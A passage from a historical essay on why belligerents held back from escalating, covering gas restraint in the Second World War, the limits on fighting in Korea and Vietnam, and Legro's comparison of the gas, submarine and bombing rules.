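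He was wrong. American censors had stopped journals from publishing work on related chemicals to protect research on the insecticide DDT, and von Hippel suggests that Ambros took this as a sign of secret research on nerve agents. The account of this conversation comes from the record of a post-war trial in which Ambros was a defendant, and he had reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas. If the account is accurate, Germany held back partly because it feared retaliation with a weapon its enemies did not have. Germany's own tabun did not deter the Allies, because they did not discover it until April 1945.

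Hitler had other reasons to hold back. Mustard gas had temporarily blinded him in 1918, and Kleber and Birdsell list his personal dislike of gas as a constant influence on German policy. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) attributes Germany's neglect of gas partly to shortages of raw materials and the early success of conventional attacks. Germany's experts decided that a gas warhead would add little to the V-1 and V-2, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany fired at England from 1944. The German army also moved much of its supplies by horse, and Hermann Göring, head of the Luftwaffe, said at Nuremberg that this had left it exposed to a gas attack (Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*).

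Doubts about the usefulness of gas best explain Germany's restraint during its advances of 1939 to 1941, but not in 1944, when it was on the defensive and mustard gas on the Normandy beaches could have done great damage. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops there, thought that even a light sprinkling on Omaha Beach would have been decisive. An American army expert later estimated that gas could have delayed the invasion by six months. By 1944 Allied bombers could reach every German city, and fear of retaliation from the air is the most convincing explanation for Germany's decision not to use gas on the beaches.

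German forces grew more careful with gas in the spring of 1945, although their government had almost nothing left to protect and that fear should have faded. They used scarce transport to move gas stocks out of the Allies' path, because destroying the stocks might have released gas and given the enemy a pretext. After an accident at a depot on 18 April contaminated the surrounding area, the military high command proposed telling the Allies where the other depots were, but Hitler refused. One historian whom Legro cites has suggested that Hitler also ordered gas attacks in the last weeks and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers would have had more reason than Hitler to consider what would happen to them after the war.

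### Accidents at Bari and Anzio

On the night of 2 December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first. The ship exploded. Mustard mixed with the oil on the water, where hundreds of sailors were swimming, and a toxic cloud drifted over the town. At least 617 servicemen suffered mustard injuries, and 83 of them died. An unknown number of civilians also died.

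General Dwight Eisenhower ordered the cause kept secret, with the approval of Roosevelt and the British War Cabinet. The secrecy made the injuries worse because doctors who did not know about the mustard gave the men warm tea and wrapped them in blankets while the men were still covered in it. When the news leaked out, the Allied chiefs admitted the accident and repeated that they would use gas only if the enemy used it first.

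Legro contrasts the Allied response to the mustard gas at Bari with Churchill's response to the stray bombs on London in August 1940, and attributes the difference to the armed services' dislike of gas. But the two events were very different, because the gas at Bari was American and harmed the Allies' own side. The Allies therefore had nothing to avenge and much to be embarrassed about.

An accident at the Anzio beachhead a few months later tested the restraint more directly, because this time the gas drifted towards the enemy. According to Lord Ritchie-Calder, a wartime official at the British Foreign Office, a German shell hit an Allied gas dump, and the Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was unintentional. The German believed him, although a lie would have put him at a disadvantage. If Ritchie-Calder remembered correctly, the two commanders settled the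 matter much as the Saxon soldier had settled the stray salvo in the trenches, each expecting the other side to want gas kept out of the battle.

### Tarawa and the Normandy landings

The United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing the Pacific atoll of Tarawa in November 1943. In mid-December Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas against Japan. He argued that American control of the air removed any danger of Japanese reprisals and that gas could shorten the war and save many American lives. Some newspapers agreed. The New York *Daily News* declared "We Should Gas Japan", but about 75 percent of Americans opposed using gas first.

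Major General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division, did not dispute that gas would work against Japan, but he turned Porter down because he feared that Germany would treat it as an excuse to use gas on the Allied troops who were to land in France. Japan thus benefited from Germany's ability to retaliate. Handy's objection alone was enough to settle the matter, but the navy's commander, Admiral Ernest King, also thought that no gas was as effective as high explosive, "hit for hit and pound for pound". Stocks in the Pacific were also small, enough for the central Pacific forces to gas an area about the size of Iwo Jima.

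Before the landings Churchill proposed reducing the number of workers making gas, but the Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare persuaded him to wait until the troops were ashore. The British chiefs of staff also worried about Eisenhower's plan to use white phosphorus, which makes smoke and starts fires but also burns people badly. The Ministry of Defence warned that using it as an incendiary was legal but that using it mainly against soldiers might not be. If the Germans took it for a breach of the Protocol, they might reply with gas. Eisenhower refused to give it up, and the landings were over before the dispute reached Churchill. Even the simplest of the 1939 limits left some room for legal argument, but the German army did not take advantage of it.

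### Churchill's minute of July 1944

Germany began firing V-1s at England about a week after the Normandy landings, and they killed some 2,700 people in the first weeks. British intelligence expected the V-2 to be far worse. It estimated that each rocket would carry three to seven tons of explosive, rather than the actual one ton, and officials feared up to 4,000 casualties from each. On 6 July Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He would use gas only if Britain's survival was at stake or it would shorten the war by a year.

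Churchill dismissed the moral objection to gas. He wrote that both sides had used it in the First World War without complaint from the Church, while bombing open cities had been forbidden then and was now routine, so the rules were a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. He thought fear of retaliation was the only reason the Germans had not used gas on the Normandy beaches. By his estimate, Britain could probably deliver twenty tons of gas for every German ton, and could drench the cities of the Ruhr until most of the people there needed constant medical care.

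Twelve days later he suggested to a War Cabinet committee that Britain threaten Germany with gas to prevent the V-2 attacks. The scientist R. V. Jones, who was there, recalled that some spoke firmly against the idea and nobody supported it (Jones and Lewis (1987), in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*).

The chiefs of staff answered in late July. They listed about sixty German cities as possible targets, and Cherwell calculated that the RAF had enough mustard gas to contaminate some 900 square miles. But the chiefs advised against using gas. They thought it would divert bombers from more effective attacks and would not decide the war or greatly shorten it. They also thought Germany would probably retaliate against English cities, and perhaps against prisoners of war. Churchill replied that he was unconvinced but could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He wanted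 the subject raised again if things got worse.

Lewis concludes from this exchange that military arguments and the threat of retaliation kept gas off the battlefield, and that the Protocol had virtually no effect. He is right that the chiefs gave only military reasons in their report, but Churchill had told them to leave morality out and had mocked the "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists" who might bring it in. An officer who found gas repugnant would have done best to argue that it was inefficient. The report is therefore good evidence that the military case for gas was weak, but it gives little indication of what the chiefs would have advised if that case had been strong.

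In *Holding Their Breath* (2023), the historian M. Girard Dorsey finds from British, American and Canadian records that neither experts nor the public in these countries regarded gas as obsolete or as taboo, meaning shameful to use whatever the gain. The proposals by Dill, Porter and Churchill support this conclusion. In his review, Overy agrees that the Allies might have accepted the world's disapproval if they had thought gas necessary, but he thinks the prospect of disapproval made them hesitate. He criticizes Dorsey for writing little about why Germany and Japan held back.

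Some individuals did treat gas as a taboo, including Henderson and Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff. Leahy told the president in 1944 that chemical and biological attacks would violate every Christian ethic he had ever heard of. Men with such views did not run the whole government, but a few held posts from which they could obstruct a proposal to use gas, and Roosevelt could forbid it outright.

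### The Pacific in 1945

Restraint in the war against Japan is the hardest to explain by fear of retaliation. The United States had made eighteen times as much gas as Japan, and Japanese aircraft could not deliver gas against American troops outside the home islands, let alone against American cities. After 8 May 1945 Germany could no longer retaliate on Japan's behalf. In the repeated game, restraint should be least likely to last when retaliation hardly hurts, as in this case.

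The American army wanted to abandon its restraint on gas. After the heavy losses on Iwo Jima, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas on Okinawa before the landings there. He later said that it would have kept the defenders in their masks for about a week and left them too weak to resist, but that the British had opposed it because they feared a last German gas attack in Europe. Bernstein found no record that Marshall raised the matter with Roosevelt, who died in April 1945.

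On 29 May Marshall tried again, in a meeting with Stimson. He wanted to use gas, possibly mustard, against the last pockets of Japanese resistance, and considered it no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers American troops were already using. At the same meeting he was reluctant to drop the atomic bomb on civilians without warning. General Douglas MacArthur, the army's commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use gas of any kind on Japan at once. The official historians, writing in 1966, mention only "minor stirrings" in favour of gas near the end of the war. Bernstein's account, which uses a record of the 29 May meeting declassified later, shows that Marshall, the army's most senior officer, was behind them.

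In June the Operations Division prepared the case for Marshall. Its officers expected limited Japanese retaliation, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. They thought the American public would accept gas once people understood that it was no worse than napalm and would save soldiers' lives. In polls, support for using gas had risen to nearly 40 percent in the months after Iwo Jima. Time magazine reported after the battle for Okinawa that most military thinkers expected pouring gas into caves to save Allied lives.

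Leahy replied sharply on 20 June that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. Bernstein writes that Marshall apparently never took his plan to the new president, Harry Truman. But Richard Frank, in the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* (2020), writes that Marshall had already asked Truman in May, and that Truman refused because of Roosevelt's announced policy. Frank's short article gives no source for the meeting. In his account a president's refusal stopped the plan, whereas in Bernstein's it stalled among the chiefs. In both, Roosevelt's promise still mattered after his death, and his successor would have had to break it in public. An army report warned that the United States could not expect to hide a faked Japanese attack for long.

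Other obstacles had little to do with morality. The Army Air Forces and the navy believed that bombing and blockade might defeat Japan without an invasion. General Henry Arnold, the head of the air forces, had earlier rejected a plan to spray mustard on Japanese rice fields because he thought other targets would bring quicker results. The invasion plans did not depend on gas, and Marshall himself called it useful but not necessary. American officers also assumed they would need their allies' agreement, and the Operations Division suggested that Truman consult Stalin and the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* goes further, arguing that American gas policy reflected the alliance that controlled it.

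None of these reasons alone looks strong enough to have kept the United States from using gas throughout a long and bloody invasion. Bernstein thinks Truman, who was less committed than Roosevelt to avoiding gas, might have approved it if the fighting had gone on into the winter. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, fourteen weeks after Germany's defeat removed the main threat of retaliation. The landings for which Marshall wanted gas were still more than two months away.

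## Limits on escalation in the Korean and Vietnam wars

When the United States went to war in Korea, five years after its planners drafted a gas offensive against Japan, it had nearly 300 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested its first only ten months before the war began (Dingman 1988, *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*). The United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea or later in Vietnam, and it kept both wars out of China. No treaty or exchange of pledges like those of 1939 set these limits. Each side had to infer which limits the other would observe, and American presidents kept to theirs while several of their generals pressed for more freedom.

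### The line at the Yalu

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. That evening Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, said they could if they used atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting. Dingman notes that nobody present objected. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff set aside a suggestion by their chairman, Omar Bradley, to put atomic weapons at the disposal of MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations (UN) force in Korea. The chiefs doubted MacArthur's judgment and doubted that the bombs would be decisive.

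The 38th parallel, the border between the two Koreas, was the first limit to fail. In October 1950, with the North Korean army in retreat, UN troops crossed it to unify the country. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed, but American leaders thought he was bluffing. By the end of November, Chinese armies were driving the UN force south. Although the parallel was a very clear threshold, it did not restrain a side that expected an easy victory beyond it.

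The next line was the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from the Chinese region of Manchuria. When MacArthur wanted to bomb the bridges that Chinese troops were using, Washington let him attack only the Korean ends. It also refused to let his pilots chase enemy aircraft across the river, though some did anyway. In December he asked to blockade the Chinese coast, bomb Chinese industry and bring in Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. Truman turned him down, and MacArthur argued his case in public. On 5 April 1951 a Republican leader read Congress a letter in which MacArthur had written that there was "no substitute for victory". Truman dismissed him six days later. But Truman had not ruled out a wider war, and the same week he released nine atomic bombs to the air force in case the other side widened it first.

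*Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), a National Security Council staff paper, listed many limits on US operations. Aircraft and warships on offensive operations had to stay twelve miles off the coasts of Manchuria and the Soviet Union. The United States would not blockade China or use Chinese Nationalist troops. Commanders needed permission from Washington to bomb the power dams on the Yalu. They could use gas only in retaliation, and atomic weapons only to avert "a military disaster" and with the president's approval. They could not attack Chinese air bases, but the president could lift this ban at short notice if enemy aircraft seriously endangered the UN force.

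China and the Soviet Union did not attack the American bases in Japan. Apart from small night raids, they also spared Pusan and Inchon, the ports that supplied the UN force. They were partly unable to attack these targets. China had planned to support its armies from the air, but UN aircraft kept bombing the North Korean airfields it would have needed. But Soviet bombers could have reached Japan from Soviet territory. Each side therefore spared something the other valued. The National Security Council staff warned that UN ports and airfields made better atomic targets than anything the enemy had.

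### The air war that both governments hid

Stalin had promised China air cover, but he broke the promise in October 1950 because he feared American bombers and did not want to give the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. But Soviet fighter pilots soon joined the war in secret. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that they flew aircraft with Chinese markings, wore Chinese uniforms and had orders to speak Korean over the radio. The Americans soon heard them speaking Russian anyway. The pilots were also not allowed to fly over territory held by the UN, where a crash would have exposed them.

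Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of scholarly reviews, estimates that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel took part in the Korean War, including every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. By the Soviet count they shot down 1,097 aircraft, which is probably too high, as claims from air combat usually are. American intelligence followed much of this through intercepted radio traffic. *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, an intelligence estimate of July 1952, concluded that Soviet participation was so extensive that "a de facto air war exists" between the UN and the Soviet Union. It judged that Moscow could send more pilots to North Korea without expecting a wider war, but would see flights over UN-held territory, which Soviet pilots were avoiding, as a grave risk of a global one.

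Washington knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea but kept this from the public. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that both governments used secrecy to keep the war limited. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have faced demands to retaliate. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), calls this "tacit collusion" because the two sides hid the fighting together without agreeing to. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, he adds that exposing a breach suggests a government no longer cares much about the limit, while keeping quiet suggests it wants the limit to survive.

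The evidence that Washington knew of the Soviet involvement is strong. In the winter of 1951–1952 the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*). Washington's motive for silence is harder to establish, because an announcement might also have revealed how much Soviet radio traffic the Americans could hear. Jessica Weeks, a reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, objects that a leader who hides a confrontation risks looking weak at home. Truman ran less of that risk because he was already openly fighting a large war. Another reviewer, John Schuessler, suspects that governments conceal such clashes only in wars they could accept losing.

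In Korea, the US government could see the breach but the public could not, which left Truman free not to retaliate. This differs from the repeated game, in which breaches hidden from the rival weaken restraint.

### Towns outside the limits

No comparable limit protected North Korean towns. Washington discouraged incendiary raids on them in the first months of the war, but after Chinese troops appeared, MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy every factory, city and village between the front and the Yalu, with a few exceptions. UN aircraft dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs during the war, more than the United States had dropped in the Pacific during the Second World War. An American air force assessment found that 18 of the 22 main North Korean cities were at least half destroyed. Officials continued to call the targets military, but they now used the term for almost any building that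 could shelter troops or supplies.

North Korea could not retaliate against American cities, and its allies would not risk a wider war to do so. Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, suggests that restraint and destruction could also go together because a strong prohibition on one weapon can draw attention away from what other weapons do. Generals could burn a town with napalm without starting the argument in Washington that a single atomic bomb would have caused.

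### Eisenhower and the "tabu"

Tannenwald's main claim is that American leaders held back because they believed nuclear weapons were wrong, even when they had little retaliation to fear. Truman said later that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" people in Chinese cities. Dean Rusk, then the State Department's head of Far Eastern affairs, thought Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations.

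Using nuclear weapons in Korea also posed practical problems. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told MacArthur that Korea offered many large targets, but that almost no troops had trained for nuclear fighting. A test that autumn confirmed how hard it was to find masses of enemy soldiers in time to bomb them. Officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to see good targets where its opponents saw none, so it is hard to know whether the lack of targets was a reason for restraint or an excuse for it. Tannenwald argues that Truman's dislike of the weapon had itself slowed preparations for using it.

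Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to end the Korean War and regarded the atomic bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". He suggested the Kaesong area, near the front, as a target. His National Security Council discussed using the bomb seven times that spring. On 31 March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles conceded that they could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time. Their remarks are good evidence that the constraint existed, because both men resented it and were speaking in private.

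Tannenwald concludes that American leaders worried far more about the nuclear taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. The minutes of the 20 May meeting (National Security Council, 1953) do not fit this conclusion well. The Joint Chiefs said a greater effort would mean extending the war beyond Korea, and Eisenhower took them to mean that it would also require the atomic bomb. He said his only real worry was Soviet intervention, especially air attacks on Japan's almost defenceless cities. The Council nevertheless adopted the chiefs' plan as a general guide in case the truce talks failed.

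According to Tannenwald, the plan began with mustard gas, which would drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and expose them to atomic bombs. The United States would have given up two restraints in one operation. The preparations would have taken about a year. Within weeks the Chinese accepted terms, so Eisenhower, like Churchill in 1940, never had to make the final decision. The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July 1953. Dulles later said that a nuclear warning had brought about the armistice, but historians dispute this, and Stalin's death in March may have mattered more.

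The UN side also used the threat of a wider war to protect the armistice. All the countries fighting in its force agreed to declare that, if the communists attacked again, it would probably be impossible to confine the war to Korea.

### Bombing rules in Vietnam

Lyndon Johnson's advisers remembered that China had entered the Korean War after UN forces advanced towards the Yalu. The United States sent more than half a million troops to defend South Vietnam and bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, but Johnson would not invade the North. He also kept bombers out of a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles wide along the Chinese border. Attacks within 30 nautical miles of the centre of Hanoi, or within 10 of the centre of Haiphong, the main port, needed special permission. Haiphong's harbour stayed open, although it received most of the Soviet supplies, because bombs or mines there might have sunk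 Soviet ships. The White House approved many of the targets.

In the spring of 1965 China said, first through Pakistan and then through a British diplomat in Beijing, that it would not start a war with the United States, but that if the Americans attacked China, the war would have no boundaries. From that June it sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam. About 320,000 served there over the next few years, peaking at about 170,000 in 1967. They repaired railways and fired at American aircraft but stayed out of South Vietnam. American intelligence knew about them, but Johnson did not use their presence to justify attacking China.

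Tannenwald considers Vietnam the harder test of the nuclear taboo. The United States had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, such as ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had counted "very little, if at all". Yet in 1967 a White House official drawing up a list of possible measures called the use of low-yield nuclear weapons "virtually unthinkable". When North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak.

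The RAND physicist Samuel Cohen had met the same resistance in 1965. He described to State Department planners a weapon that would use a small nuclear explosion to drive metal projectiles and have only conventional effects on the target. They opposed it unanimously, and still objected when he proposed setting off the explosion in the United States. They objected to any nuclear explosion in war, however little harm it did, so the line was as simple as "no gas".

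Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his staff prepared Duck Hook, a plan to bomb Hanoi and Haiphong, mine the harbours and perhaps use nuclear weapons on supply routes. He cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald thinks Nixon did not consider nuclear weapons wrong but feared the reaction of people who did. But the protests were against the war as a whole, so they are weaker evidence of a taboo against nuclear weapons in particular.

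### What changed in 1972

In 1972 Nixon lifted several of Johnson's limits on attacking North Vietnam. He had visited Beijing in February and was due in Moscow in May for arms control talks when North Vietnam invaded the South on 30 March with tanks and heavy artillery. On 8 May Nixon announced that the navy was mining Haiphong and North Vietnam's other ports, and American bombers returned to targets around Hanoi. The Soviet leaders protested but still received him two weeks later. In December, when peace talks stalled, he sent B-52 heavy bombers against Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days. The raids killed more than 1,600 civilians by North Vietnam's count.

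| American action | Korea, 1950–1953 | Vietnam, 1965–1968 | Vietnam, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking China | No, apart from stray or pursuing aircraft | No, apart from stray aircraft | No |
| Invading the communist North | Yes, and China entered the war | No | No |
| Closing the North's ports | Yes | No | Yes, with mines |
| Bombing the North's main cities | Yes, with few limits | Only selected targets | Yes, with far fewer limits |
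| Using nuclear weapons | No | No | No |

Fear of a wider war explains more of the limits in this table than any other explanation does. It accounts for the restraint at the Chinese border, the decision to leave the harbour open and the decision not to invade North Vietnam. It also fits the timing of the change. Geography was the same in 1972 as in 1967, but China and the Soviet Union now had better relations with Washington to lose. The two years are not fully comparable, because by 1972 North Vietnam had also begun a conventional invasion and most American troops had gone home, which gave Nixon military reasons to bomb harder.

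Geographical lines help explain where fighting stopped, but less often explain why it stopped there. Pilots on both sides could recognize the Yalu and the edge of UN-held territory as boundaries, as Schelling's theory of thresholds would predict. The restrictions on bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong could be loosened gradually, and Johnson allowed attacks inside those zones one target at a time during 1966 and 1967. But the 38th parallel was also a conspicuous line, and American leaders sent troops across it when they thought China would not fight.

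The nuclear taboo is most useful for explaining why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where the direct danger of retaliation was small. Even there, it overlaps with another explanation, because American officials also worried that nuclear strikes would bring China into the war and that defeating China would then require more nuclear weapons. Tannenwald claims that the taboo was a necessary part of the explanation, not that it explains most of the restraint. The taboo does little to explain the limits on attacking Manchurian airfields or Haiphong's docks, which American generals were willing to bomb with conventional weapons.

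### The case against the limits

MacArthur complained that the enemy could rest, train and rebuild in Manchuria while his own men died in Korea. Some evidence supports this. According to the July 1952 intelligence estimate, communist ground forces in Korea grew from 509,000 to 947,000 in the year after truce talks began, and the number of their jet fighters more than doubled. The National Security Council staff thought this ability to reinforce had made the communists less willing to compromise. General James Gavin, who promoted battlefield nuclear weapons, wrote that there had been worthwhile targets in the summer of 1950 "if we had had the moral courage".

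The war dragged on partly because of the limits, but also because of a dispute over prisoners. By early summer 1951 both sides were willing to stop short of a clear victory, according to an essay published by the National Archives. They then settled every major point except whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go. The United States refused to force them to return, even though that meant a longer war. A wider war would also have exposed Japan and the Korean ports to attack, a risk the critics tended to overlook.

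Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, similarly argued that restricted, gradual bombing in Vietnam gave the North time to build air defences and move supplies, and that attacks like those of 1972 could have won the war years earlier. The historian Mark Clodfelter answered in 1989 that the two campaigns faced different enemies. Before 1968 the communist forces in the South fought mainly as guerrillas and needed only about 34 tons of outside supplies a day, a few truckloads that bombing could not reliably stop. The army that invaded in 1972 depended on fuel and ammunition. Nixon was also asking for less, since the peace agreement of January 1973 let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, which they conquered two years later.

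Invading North Vietnam might have achieved more than bombing it, but was also the step most likely to bring China into the war. The Joint Chiefs rated that danger lower than Johnson's civilian advisers did, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said that the Chiefs' recommendations had appalled him. Nobody can show who was right, but Johnson had good reason to take a Chinese warning seriously, because China had acted on its warning in Korea in 1950 and already had troops in North Vietnam.

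MacArthur and Westmoreland were each responsible for winning a war in one country. A president would also have had to answer for the consequences if Japanese cities burned, or if the United States broke with its allies or went to war with China, so breaking a limit could look ruinous to him even when his commander saw little harm in it. The positions were reversed in the trench truces, where the men at the front wanted quiet and headquarters wanted raids.

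Presidents were not always more cautious than their military advisers. In the spring of 1953, Eisenhower argued that atomic weapons would be cheaper than conventional ones, while his military advisers doubted that atomic weapons would be much use inside Korea.

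## Why gas restraint held when the others failed: the cases compared

In 1953 Eisenhower's military advisers doubted that atomic weapons would achieve much inside Korea, and their doubts may have helped to preserve a limit that the president was ready to drop. Legro thinks beliefs of this kind also decided which limits survived the Second World War. A country tended to abandon a limit if its armed services thought the forbidden form of attack suited their way of fighting, and to keep it if they saw no place for that attack. Other scholars credit the shame attached to gas, its poor performance in battle, or the fear of retaliation. Any of these might explain why the limit on gas held, so the harder test is to explain the failure of the limits on submarines and bombing as well.

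### Legro's eight cases

Legro made the full comparison in his book *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). The book covers eight cases, each one country's policy on one form of warfare. Most are British or German policies on submarines, bombing or gas. For each case, he first asked what the country wanted, then how the enemy's behaviour affected it.

He then compared two sets of predictions, one based on military culture and the other on the balance of power. For the first, he used pre-war plans, regulations, exercises, internal letters and memoirs to establish how each service expected to win a war. He predicted that a service whose plans relied on the forbidden form of attack would push its government to escalate, while one whose plans had no place for it would favour restraint even under provocation. For the second, he started from each side's forces, geography and vulnerability, not from what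 officers believed, and predicted that a country would want a limit lifted if that would hurt the enemy more than itself.

Legro used military culture to predict who would escalate. He expected Germany to escalate at sea, because its submarine service had trained to attack trade, and Britain to escalate in the air, because the RAF believed bombers could win a war by themselves. He expected restraint from British submarines and from the Luftwaffe, which planned mainly to defeat enemy air forces and support the army and navy. He also expected both countries to refrain from using gas, because their armies disliked it. By his count, predictions based on culture were right in seven of the eight cases and those based on the balance of power in three, while random yes-or-no guesses would be right in about four.

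His 1994 article applies the same idea to accidents and provocations, and compares it with three older theories. One comes from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that chance and confusion, which he called friction, disrupt every plan in war. Legro illustrates this with the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, when helicopters flew into dust clouds that forecasters had not predicted and a busload of travellers arrived at the secret landing site. Friction explains why accidents happen, but not why Germany ignored a British bombing raid while Britain retaliated for a German one.

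The political scientist Robert Jervis and others developed the idea of the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other feel less safe. It predicts escalation where striking first brings an advantage, because each side then fears that the other will strike first. At Wounded Knee in 1890, for example, American soldiers were searching a Sioux village when a rifle went off by accident, and both sides opened fire. Traditional organization theory predicts escalation more generally, because it holds that armed services everywhere want independence from civilians and prefer to attack. All of them should therefore press to drop limits once a war has begun. This theory has trouble explaining the case of gas, because several armies argued against using it.

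Legro's theory predicts that a service's reaction to an incident depends on whether it favours the forbidden weapon. A service that favours it will stress the enemy's guilt, want to use the incident as propaganda and point out the advantages of escalating. A service that dislikes it will play the incident down, accept that it was an accident whatever the evidence, and try to show the enemy goodwill. The German army's handling of the Polish mustard gas at Jaslo fits the second description closely. The British reaction to the sinking of the *Athenia* fits it less well. The Royal Navy looked down on submarine attacks on trade, yet Britain treated the sinking as deliberate. It did, however, wait until the following spring before attacking German shipping without restriction.

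### Decisions left to the experts

Legro expects the armed services' preferences to count for more when a decision is urgent, when the operation is complex, and when few people outside the service understand it. Ministers then have little time to object and nobody else to ask. British bombing policy from 1940 fits this. The War Cabinet could forbid a target, but it relied on the Air Staff to tell it which targets bombers could find and what hitting them would achieve. Decisions about gas were usually slower. Churchill's request of July 1944 spent about three weeks in committees, although he still depended on the chiefs of staff for the calculation.

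The argument makes Legro's one failed prediction more damaging. Under his theory, the U.S. Navy should have kept the submarine rules, because it believed in battleships and had neglected the submarine as a weapon against trade. Instead, the navy dropped the rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Naval officers made this urgent decision with little or no civilian involvement, so the navy's culture should have had an unusually strong influence.

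The American strategic position explains the decision better, because Japan depended on imports that submarines could cut off. Holwitt later found that the navy had settled on the policy before Pearl Harbor, which also weakens the idea that the shock of the attack overrode the navy's usual beliefs.

A defender of Legro could reply that he looked at the wrong beliefs. American naval planners had intended for decades to blockade Japan, so attacking its trade suited their way of war even if submariners had trained to fight warships. The theory would then fit the case, but if a researcher can choose between planners' beliefs and crews' beliefs after learning what happened, almost any outcome will confirm it.

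### Whether the stronger rules lasted longer

In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro tested the idea that states keep the rules they have accepted most firmly. He judged each rule by its specificity (how clearly it defines what it forbids), durability (how long it has existed and how well it has withstood violations), and concordance (how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy).

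By these standards, the submarine rule looked stronger than the gas rule before the war. It set out in detail what a captain had to do and drew on a much older naval custom. More than forty states had accepted it, including Germany and Japan, and it did not release them if an enemy broke it. The United States and Japan were not parties to the Geneva Protocol, and several of its most important members had reserved the right to retaliate. Italy had violated it in Ethiopia a few years earlier. Yet gas restraint outlasted submarine restraint, the opposite of what the strength of the rules would predict. Only bombing fits the prediction, because its rules were the vaguest and they failed.

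The ranking depends on how specificity is defined and how much weight it gets. The submarine rule was precise about search and rescue but not about what counted as a merchant ship, whereas "no gas" left much less to argue about. A scholar who scored the rules by how easily both sides could recognize a breach might put gas first. But greater precision would probably not have saved the submarine rule, because the American order of December 1941 set the whole rule aside rather than exploiting an unclear definition.

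Legro's test also measures a rule's standing mainly by its text, history and formal support. Governments might feel more ashamed of breaking a treaty that is weak by these measures than one that is strong, and Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald base their explanation on this kind of difference.

### Why gas aroused a special dread

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), accept that belligerents feared retaliation with gas. They ask why that fear restrained them more than the fear of fire-bombing or of submarine attacks on civilian ships, which were also terrible. They argue that politicians and the public had come to treat gas as a separate kind of weapon, one that a government might be expected never to use. Retaliation deterred because it would have meant breaking that expectation as well as suffering the casualties.

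They trace the line to a series of accidents. The Hague conference of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had made such a shell, and the delegates agreed partly because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies wanted tariffs and the army's gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Campaigners against gas used the same frightening predictions. At the Washington conference, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended limiting gas in the same way as other weapons, by prohibiting its use against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. Delegates could present this as merely restating the 1899 rule, and the Geneva Protocol then reused it.

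This history helps explain how gas acquired a worse reputation than its effects alone justified. Soldiers could protect themselves against it better than against most new weapons. Legro notes that the Allies in the Pacific accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, yet some people considered it illegitimate to gas them there.

Price and Tannenwald also point to wars in which an army could have used gas without facing gas in return. Their examples include the Spanish Civil War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Korea, Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the American campaign against Japan. These cases are a serious problem for the view that retaliation explains everything, but some are weaker evidence than others. Soviet forces may have used gas on Afghan civilians. The Pacific war tests that view only in the fourteen weeks after Germany's defeat,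 when the threat of German retaliation was gone.

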